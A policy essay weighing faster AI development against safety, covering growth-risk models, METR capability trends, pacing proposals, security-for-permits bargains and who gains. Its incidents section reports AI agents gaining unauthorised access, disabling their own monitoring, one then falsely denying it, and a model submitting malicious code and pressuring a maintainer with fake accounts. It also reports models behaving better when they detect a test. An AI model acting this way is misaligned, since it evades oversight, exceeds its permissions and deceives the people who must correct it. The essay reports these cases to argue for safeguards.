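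Drug approval is a better case for speed. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. Later researchers noted that discovery had also slowed in Britain, which didn't have the same law, so the law explains only part of the fall. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the change saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs.

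But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, and an FDA scientist estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Use eventually revealed the harm, but only after tens of thousands of people had suffered it. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat concluded in 2019 that the FDA's standard of proof is too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments and may be too lax for some milder ones. Their result supports different standards for different risks rather than faster approval for every drug.

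Restrictions don't always last, either. Biologists agreed in 1974 to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed most of them within a few years. Some rules do outlive their purpose, and AEI proposes making Congress reconsider them periodically. An expiry date addresses the third premise and still allows a rule in the meantime.

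### What a race with China justifies

Chilson and Smith assert that China will take the lead if America slows down, but that lead could be in any of several areas. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the technology's "single greatest risk." His remedy was to push AI into the American economy as fast as possible, which has more to do with adopting AI than with developing the most advanced models.

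History gives some support to that emphasis. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained lasting power from technologies such as electricity more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. If AI is similar, a country with slightly weaker models but better-trained engineers could overtake the inventor. The comparison would fail if the first country to build a much more capable system could use it to stay ahead permanently.

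A lead in frontier AI is also easier to lose than a skilled workforce. If spies steal a model's parameters, their government gets the results of years of work without having to do it, and faster development then speeds up both sides. Strong security and limits on sales of advanced chips both protect a lead, and the chip limits slow the rival without shortening anyone's safety tests.

Whether to rush depends partly on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose that careful development gives a country an even chance of winning, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Rushing raises its chance of winning to 70% if there is no catastrophe, but raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Count a win as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's win as w. Then rushing is better only if

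0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3w) > 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5w),

which is true when w is below about 0.55. A government that thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe should rush, and one that thinks it would be unpleasant but tolerable shouldn't. The other side faces the same choice, and if both rush, neither gains much ground and the danger is higher for both. In a formal model of such races, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding competitors can make a disaster more likely, and so can knowing how far the others have got.

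Competition with China is a good reason to use AI quickly to find and repair software flaws, because attackers will use it to find the same flaws. It is also a reason to build power plants sooner. But it is irrelevant to most consumer products, and it is a poor reason to skip a short test before release unless the lead is so small that a few weeks would decide the race.

### How much risk faster growth could be worth

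The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should stop when

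v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in America at about $250,000 and consumption at $40,000 a person, so v is now about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The two cases below set today's consumption to 1.

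For γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or c ≈ 55. At 10% growth, c reaches that level in 4/0.10 = 40 years. With a risk of 1% a year, the total risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

For γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57. Growth takes ln(1.57)/0.10 ≈ 4.5 years to reach that level, and the total risk over those years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5) ≈ 4%.

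Changing the assumption about human preferences therefore cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in 23. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption. Jones says he made up the figures of 1% and 2%.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once, and AI may also help people live longer. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

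| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because rich people gain little from becoming richer. Longer lives justify much more risk, so Andreessen's claim about lives matters more to the case for speed than any income forecast. But in Jones's example, AI has to double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years to justify that additional risk.

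Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added that option in a 2024 extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. His corrected calculations show that a pause is best under some assumptions.

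Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the best formal defence of Cowen's premise about stagnation. They let the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depend on the level of technology, A. The total risk humanity runs is then

∫ δ(A)/(speed at A) dA,

where the speed is how fast technology is moving when it passes level A. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year before it reaches safety. If that takes 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%. At double the speed, it takes 25 years and the chance is about 4.9%. If technology stops halfway, the 0.2% risk continues for ever and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

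Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will pay more for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have, and faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model depends on the assumption that every technology speeds up together. In their own counterexample, dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. Developing frontier AI faster without also speeding up defences is much closer to the counterexample than to the main model. *AI acceleration*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses their paper to present faster AI as "the solution to AI risk", which goes well beyond what the model supports.

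The result also requires the danger to come from time spent at a given level of technology. If it comes instead from each new step, as when a laboratory switches on a new kind of system, going faster only brings the same risk forward. If haste makes the steps more dangerous, it can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in their revised abstract that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Stagnation is therefore not typically the safest choice, but growth can still be too fast.

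The argument also requires governments to respond sensibly as their countries get richer. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the argument, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The fourth and fifth premises would then conflict, because growing richer won't make rivals careful if they will never slow down for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, adds that the argument applies to an economy in which humans are still in charge.

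Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about advanced AI, considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would let them live about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

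(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. The enormous gain in lifespan drives this result. If AI extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety improves. If people have 40 years left on average, each has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year delay. If a year of safety work cuts the risk from launching from 50% to 45%, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%. This makes success 10% more likely, so the delay is well worth it. If the work cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, success becomes only about 1% more likely, and it is better to launch without waiting.

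Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn the most about safety during the pause, because they would have the real system to study. His paper therefore supports developing frontier AI quickly but not releasing it immediately. The plan works only if the leading developer can pause before release, which it may not be able to do if rivals won't wait.

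*Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people alive now. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count as well, even very long delays can be right when they reduce the risk of extinction. People may also care about more than their own lifespan. In a forum discussion of the paper, one participant accepted that concern for one's children favours a later launch, though concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's case for speed altogether and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

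### Which of the three speeds brings the benefits

Most of the benefits that advocates describe depend on adoption, which is still uneven. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

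These figures probably understate the benefits, because customers may gain from cheaper services that add nothing to profits. But most American businesses could buy a capable model today and haven't started using one. If model quality were the main obstacle, the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should have risen as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will limit how quickly AI affects society. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating its own research and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. In medicine, however, they expect AI to speed up drug discovery more easily than clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They apply the abundance method to this problem by asking how the institutions that use AI could make trials faster, for example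 by replacing some of them with computer simulations. Many people don't ask this because they are confident either that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that little will change.

Capability matters more where a computer can check the answer. A stronger model can prove a theorem or repair a program without any hospital or school reorganising. Kapoor and colleagues describe rapid progress on such tasks and a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, an open-ended task, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. A superintelligence might also redesign institutions, run its own laboratories and persuade regulators. The speed of frontier AI development would then matter far more than we would expect from today's adoption figures. That possibility increases both the benefits and the dangers of faster development.

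Building data centres faster helps adoption as well as frontier development, because the added capacity lets companies serve more users at lower prices. A government that mainly wants the benefits of AI could build quickly and reserve some of the new capacity for hospitals, universities and small firms.

The reasons organisations give for not using AI show whether faster model development or faster rule changes would help them. If a hospital turns down a diagnostic model because it misses too many tumours, a better model would help. If the model is accurate but the hospital's lawyers can't agree who is liable for a mistake, the hospital needs a new liability rule.

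## Judging the objection that speed leaves too little time for safety

People who want frontier AI to develop more slowly think it differs from housing in two ways. A city that has permitted too few homes can end the shortage by letting more be built, though its residents will have paid high rents in the meantime. A very capable model, however, could do irreversible harm, for example by helping someone make a dangerous virus or by acting outside its developer's control. Its developers also may not know how to prevent this, because they don't program a model's aims directly.

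Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. A model can earn them by doing what its developers want or by doing something that only looks right on the tests, and it can be hard to tell which until the model meets a new situation. To fix a fault, a team has to notice it, find the cause, change the training and check that the fault has gone and isn't better hidden. If a stronger model arrives before they finish, they have to start again on a system that may have different faults.

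In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Governments move even more slowly, and in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

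### How the build-out feeds the frontier

The objection is about how fast frontier AI advances. A hospital that starts using an existing diagnostic model hardly brings the next, more capable model closer. But frontier developers need computing and research labour, and the abundance agenda would supply more of both.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more of the research and the extra research produces better models. How much a new data centre adds to this depends on whether researchers are short of computing for their experiments. As a rough illustration, suppose that

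research effort = √(computing × labour).

Doubling the computing alone then raises research effort by 41%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. If computing were the only bottleneck, doubling it would double the effort, and extra researchers would add nothing. Davidson thinks recent progress at Anthropic rules out that extreme view, because additional AI labour has sped up research there without causing a shortage of computing. A shortage could still appear later, and permits and power lines would then affect the pace of frontier AI development more than they do now.

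Someone can accept all this and still support the build-out, but they need a rule about what developers do with the new capacity.

### How fast the models are improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended.

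*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. At the reported rate, a year-long security project that starts when models can handle 27-hour tasks would finish when they can handle 270-hour ones.

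The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

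Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the results good enough. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best model came close to the required standard, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that developers find it harder to train models on work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

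Naam (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and need little background knowledge, so a large gap is plausible. Naam's figures are good evidence against AI replacing whole research teams soon, but weaker evidence against the safety objection, because AI can greatly speed up research by doing only the parts that a computer can check.

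AI has apparently sped up AI development at Anthropic. METR's staff spent months inside the company and concluded that its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck ahead, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company told investors it "may imminently meet".

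Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The public data also fit a milder reading, in which progress jumped once when a larger family of models arrived and then continued at 1.63 times the old rate (dprkay, *dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Even in that case, safety teams have much less time per generation of models than they had two years ago.

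### What went wrong in tests and in use

Faster improvement would matter less if developers could reliably control the systems it produces. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The most embarrassing was the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. In another case, in July, agents gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure during a test of their hacking skills. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

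Nineteen cases is a small number for a company whose agents carry out an enormous number of tasks, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the count doesn't show how often such cases occur. The unexplained cases are more worrying than the number, because a developer that doesn't know why an agent disabled its monitoring can't be confident that it has fixed the cause.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a similar case from July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users would not have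 had access to the model with this setup.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked it separately. Teaching a model that an action is wrong therefore isn't enough to prevent the action. Newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may be due to models behaving better when they detect a test.

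The people who build the systems have become more worried too. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. These employees know more about the models than outsiders do, but reporters hear mostly from people worried enough to talk, so the story can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is right, and a rule that covers only public releases would let a company use a model it can't control to build the next one.

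None of these incidents did irreversible damage, so the case for slowing down depends on a forecast that similar failures will continue in much more capable models. That forecast is reasonable, since the developers haven't found a general fix and the models are improving quickly, but we can't tell from these incidents how likely a catastrophe is.

### What the pacing proposals would do

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release frontier models, short of a general halt. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown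 would need. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. He also suggested that the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

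The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing a frontier model and using it to help build stronger ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so at METR's rate horizons grow in that time by a factor of

2^(60/110) ≈ 1.46 to 2^(90/110) ≈ 1.76.

During the wait, a developer that kept to the trend could go from a 27-hour horizon to one of about 39 to 48 hours. A rival that waited would also make progress in that time, because the wait rules out only one use of its newest model. It could continue doing research with the previous one.

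The wait therefore delays progress less than it might seem to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a 60-day wait to a published model of how AI research might accelerate, and superintelligence arrived about four months later. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the waiting period alone wouldn't provide that much time.

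One advantage of the wait is that it slows research more when AI contributes more. If newer models double research speed every year, researchers whose model is always 60 days older than the newest work at 2^(−60/365) ≈ 89% of full speed. If the doubling takes four months, they work at about 71%. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison is fair, but only to a point.

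Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. By the same calculation, horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically supposes that superintelligence is still six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 84 days if all the waiting time were lost.

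A second step by Anthropic may have achieved more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work. They found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a few weeks can be useful if people spend them on safety.

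### The replies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large companies can easily afford audits and evaluators that could ruin a small one, so the leading companies might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Sacks had made a broader version of the charge in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested even the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher was "orchestrated".

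People who agree with Sacks on little else also distrust the companies. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "regulatory capture" is the wrong term because big business is writing the rules in the first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants AI regulated, but not on terms set by the man whose company is winning the race.

These are good reasons for somebody else to write the law, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning. The plan's details also fit the charge poorly. A company that wanted protection would probably ask the federal government to override stricter state laws and limit its liability, as Chilson and Smith proposed in 2025. Amodei opposes both. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to be a minimum that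 states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they follow the rules. Congress could address much of the remaining worry by applying the law only to companies that spend very large sums on training.

Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks has also asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and his own company adopted 14. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and a longer wait would have let competitors catch up. A cynic can take the gap as proof that Amodei doesn't mean it, but one would also expect it if competition prevents companies from slowing down alone, as the employees argued in July. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report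 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, so a common rule would have support from the companies it binds. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that they simply want to block new competitors.

The doubt about foreign rivals is harder to answer. An American law can't bind a Chinese developer, and a treaty requiring the wait would be difficult to verify. Training a frontier model takes a huge site that satellites can see, but using a finished model for research looks, from outside, much like using it for anything else. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, though China would have to let them in first.

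Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with it, so that America has time for some caution. Whether that works depends on the size of the American lead. A four-month delay would leave most of a one-year lead but could eliminate a three-month one. A law could let the government shorten the delay when there is good evidence that a rival is close, although companies would then have a strong incentive to find such evidence.

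Häggström, by contrast, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful engineering will make the risk very small. If Häggström and Mowshowitz are right and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent model, a few months won't be enough. But a government that can't enforce a 60-day wait can't enforce a halt either, so the evaluators and reporting rules are worth having under either view.

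The drawbacks of pacing are also smaller than its opponents tend to imply. A developer can wait before using a new model for AI research without delaying its use in hospitals or drug companies, and the wait doesn't affect the models they already have. The main loss is that future models, and the discoveries made with them, arrive some months later.

### Faster building in return for security

Under the Institute for Progress (IFP) plan for Special Compute Zones, the government would help developers of clusters of at least 5 GW in return for strong security against foreign hackers. Model theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a thief can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copy.

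The bargain is affordable. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a 5 GW cluster costs about $220 billion, so security measures that added 1% would cost $2.2 billion. How much time they would add is less certain. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five levels of security. They expected the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, to need years of further work and government help. A zone that required this level from the first day might not open for a long time, so officials would probably have to start with a lower standard and raise it on fixed dates.

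If a zone saves a developer 18 months and the security work adds six, the cluster still opens a year early. The zones therefore make frontier development safer against theft but also faster, and they do nothing about a model that misbehaves in its developer's hands. Someone who shares Amodei's worry should want a further condition, such as the waiting period, outside evaluators, or a fixed share of the cluster's computing power for safety research.

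The federal government came close to this kind of bargain in January 2025, when President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security requirements and assess their models' implications for national security. President Trump revoked the order that July. His administration kept the offer of land, and its AI Action Plan calls for new security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. BAAJA's main provisions don't require data centres to secure their models.

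A condition of this kind can fail in several ways. The permit might require only "industry best practice", which the industry defines. An inspector might approve a security plan on paper without ever sending anyone to test the finished site by attacking it. The developer could copy the model to an ordinary data centre elsewhere, so the condition has to cover the model wherever it runs. And officials will hesitate to shut down a $220 billion site over a breach, so smaller penalties, such as daily fines or a temporary ban on new training runs, are more credible.

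BAAJA makes the timing of security conditions more important because it limits changes to permits. An agency that forgets a condition, or writes a vague one, may be unable to add or fix it later. The permit should include both the condition and the penalty for breaking it from the first day.

### Speeding up protection first

Selective acceleration means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones. It fits the abundance agenda well because it involves the government building something. It also addresses the weakness in the growth models that favour speed, which is their assumption that protection advances as fast as danger.

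IFP published a list of such projects in 2025 as *The Launch Sequence*. One would use AI to translate old open-source software into programming languages that rule out a common kind of security flaw. Others would find and repair flaws automatically, spot new diseases early by sequencing genetic material in samples such as sewage, and detect models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. IFP argues that companies will underinvest in these projects because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them.

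These projects don't directly slow frontier AI development. They compete with frontier developers for computing power and skilled people, but on a small scale. Some could even speed up development, since a model that is good at repairing software is also good at writing it.

The government has adopted parts of the idea. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that repair software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. The Action Plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, because screening makes it harder to build a dangerous virus.

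A software repair does not protect a hospital that still runs the old version, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Selective acceleration therefore needs faster adoption as well as faster invention, and a good programme would pay for hospitals and small utilities to update their systems. A fund for protective technology could also end up subsidising ordinary product development, because almost any AI project has some defensive use. Officials can guard against this by paying for results, such as the number of critical programs repaired and in use.

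### Paying for government tests

Government testing of frontier models, which IFP also wants, is the most widely accepted of the three designs, since the Action Plan already assigns it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its weakness is funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor in 2024, about 0.02% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. Britain gave its own testing body an initial £100 million in 2023.

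Tests needn't add much delay. If a company has to wait 60 days before it uses a new model for research, testers can work during those 60 days. Without a waiting period, a test of the same length would delay the release, or the company would allow only a few days for it.

Testing can become a formality if testers have too little time with a model or if the company keeps evidence secret. In METR's work at Anthropic, the company could redact most of the important evidence, but METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions, so readers could take them into account when judging the report. Government testers need at least that right, and they need to see the evidence itself. They also need access to models that companies use only internally, since those are the ones that speed up research.

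The British results point to a more technical problem, that good test results are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use if models increasingly recognise a test. Testers can respond by studying records of real work inside the companies and by looking inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, but both require the developer's cooperation. Because a test changes nothing if no one has to act on the result, the law should specify before testing starts which findings delay a model's use and who can lift the delay.

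## Sharing the gains and the losses

A country can build data centres quickly and control its models well, and still leave most people no better off. Increasing supply doesn't determine who owns it, and it lowers prices only if sellers compete. Suppose a professional charges $100 to check a tenant's lease, and an AI model can do it at a cost of $2. If several companies sell equally good models, competition pushes the price towards $2 and the tenant saves nearly $98. If one company has the only good model, it can charge $90 and keep $88. The professional loses the work either way. Critics of the abundance agenda expect AI to end up closer to the second case, but they give different reasons.

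### Who owns what gets built

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the technology industry, calls the agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI". It argues that AI companies can use a general case for more energy to justify a larger share for themselves, though they already use much of the clean power that abundance advocates want for everyone. The institute also objects to the public taking on risk from the companies' bet on ever larger models. It regards public money for their infrastructure as a hedge at best and a subsidy at worst. The companies keep the profit if the bet pays off, but if it fails, they may be so important to the stock market that the government has to rescue them.

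The first complaint doesn't settle much, because an argument can suit a company and still be right. The second is more serious because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. BAAJA makes data centres pay more of their grid costs, but it doesn't address a rescue.

Sandeep Vaheesan, legal director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objects that Klein and Thompson neglect the government's role as a builder. In *The Real Path to Abundance*, published in Boston Review, he argues that private companies build only when they expect a better return than they could get elsewhere, so removing a rule may not lead to much construction. In Austin, a housing boom lowered rents modestly, and developers then cut back on building. Investor-owned utilities can also obstruct power lines that threaten their profits.

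Vaheesan's model is the New Deal of the 1930s. In an essay that Common Dreams (2025) republished, he writes that private companies had refused to run power lines into the countryside, and that federal investment then brought electricity to nearly all of the country and pushed private firms to widen access and cut prices. The share of American farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in 1935 to about nine in ten by the early 1950s.

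This history applies well to transmission lines, where what is profitable and what is useful often differ, but less well to data centres, which companies are already racing to build. A public builder would also need some of the reforms that Vaheesan distrusts. Teles points out that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal's public power company, couldn't have been built under NEPA.

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies want to capture the value that whole industries now create, including software, design and legal services, and will use the money to influence politics. They think this is the main problem, and that even the fight over data centres doesn't address it. They want governments to tax AI computation and support AI systems that the public controls.

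Whether a few companies can capture that much depends on competition, and the evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that a handful of companies dominate American AI development. Among consumers who use AI, fewer than 6% use an open-source model, which anybody can run without the developer's permission. But these models have recently become much more popular on platforms where technically skilled customers shop for low prices.

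### The case for growth first

Teles thinks "a strong system of social insurance is essential to an abundant future", so he sees no conflict between building more and protecting people who lose from change. He also argues that rules written by established interests both slow growth and increase inequality. If he is right, removing them helps with both problems. Doing both is politically difficult, because Congress has passed the permitting law but no matching insurance for workers, and the builders who wanted the law have little reason to lobby for the insurance.

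Another reply is that ordinary people gain as customers. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, rejects the idea that the boom serves only oligarchs and cites studies that found large household gains from online shopping and fast internet. A cheap service can matter most to people who could never afford the expensive version. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil problems. A reliable AI legal adviser would be worth more to these people than to a company that already has lawyers.

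The claim that AI helps the poor most is plausible for particular services, such as tutoring and legal advice, but nobody has shown it for the whole household budget. Poor households spend most of their money on rent, food and transport, which a chatbot does little to make cheaper. So far the AI build-out has also pushed some prices up. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and software had become more expensive, enough to raise headline inflation.

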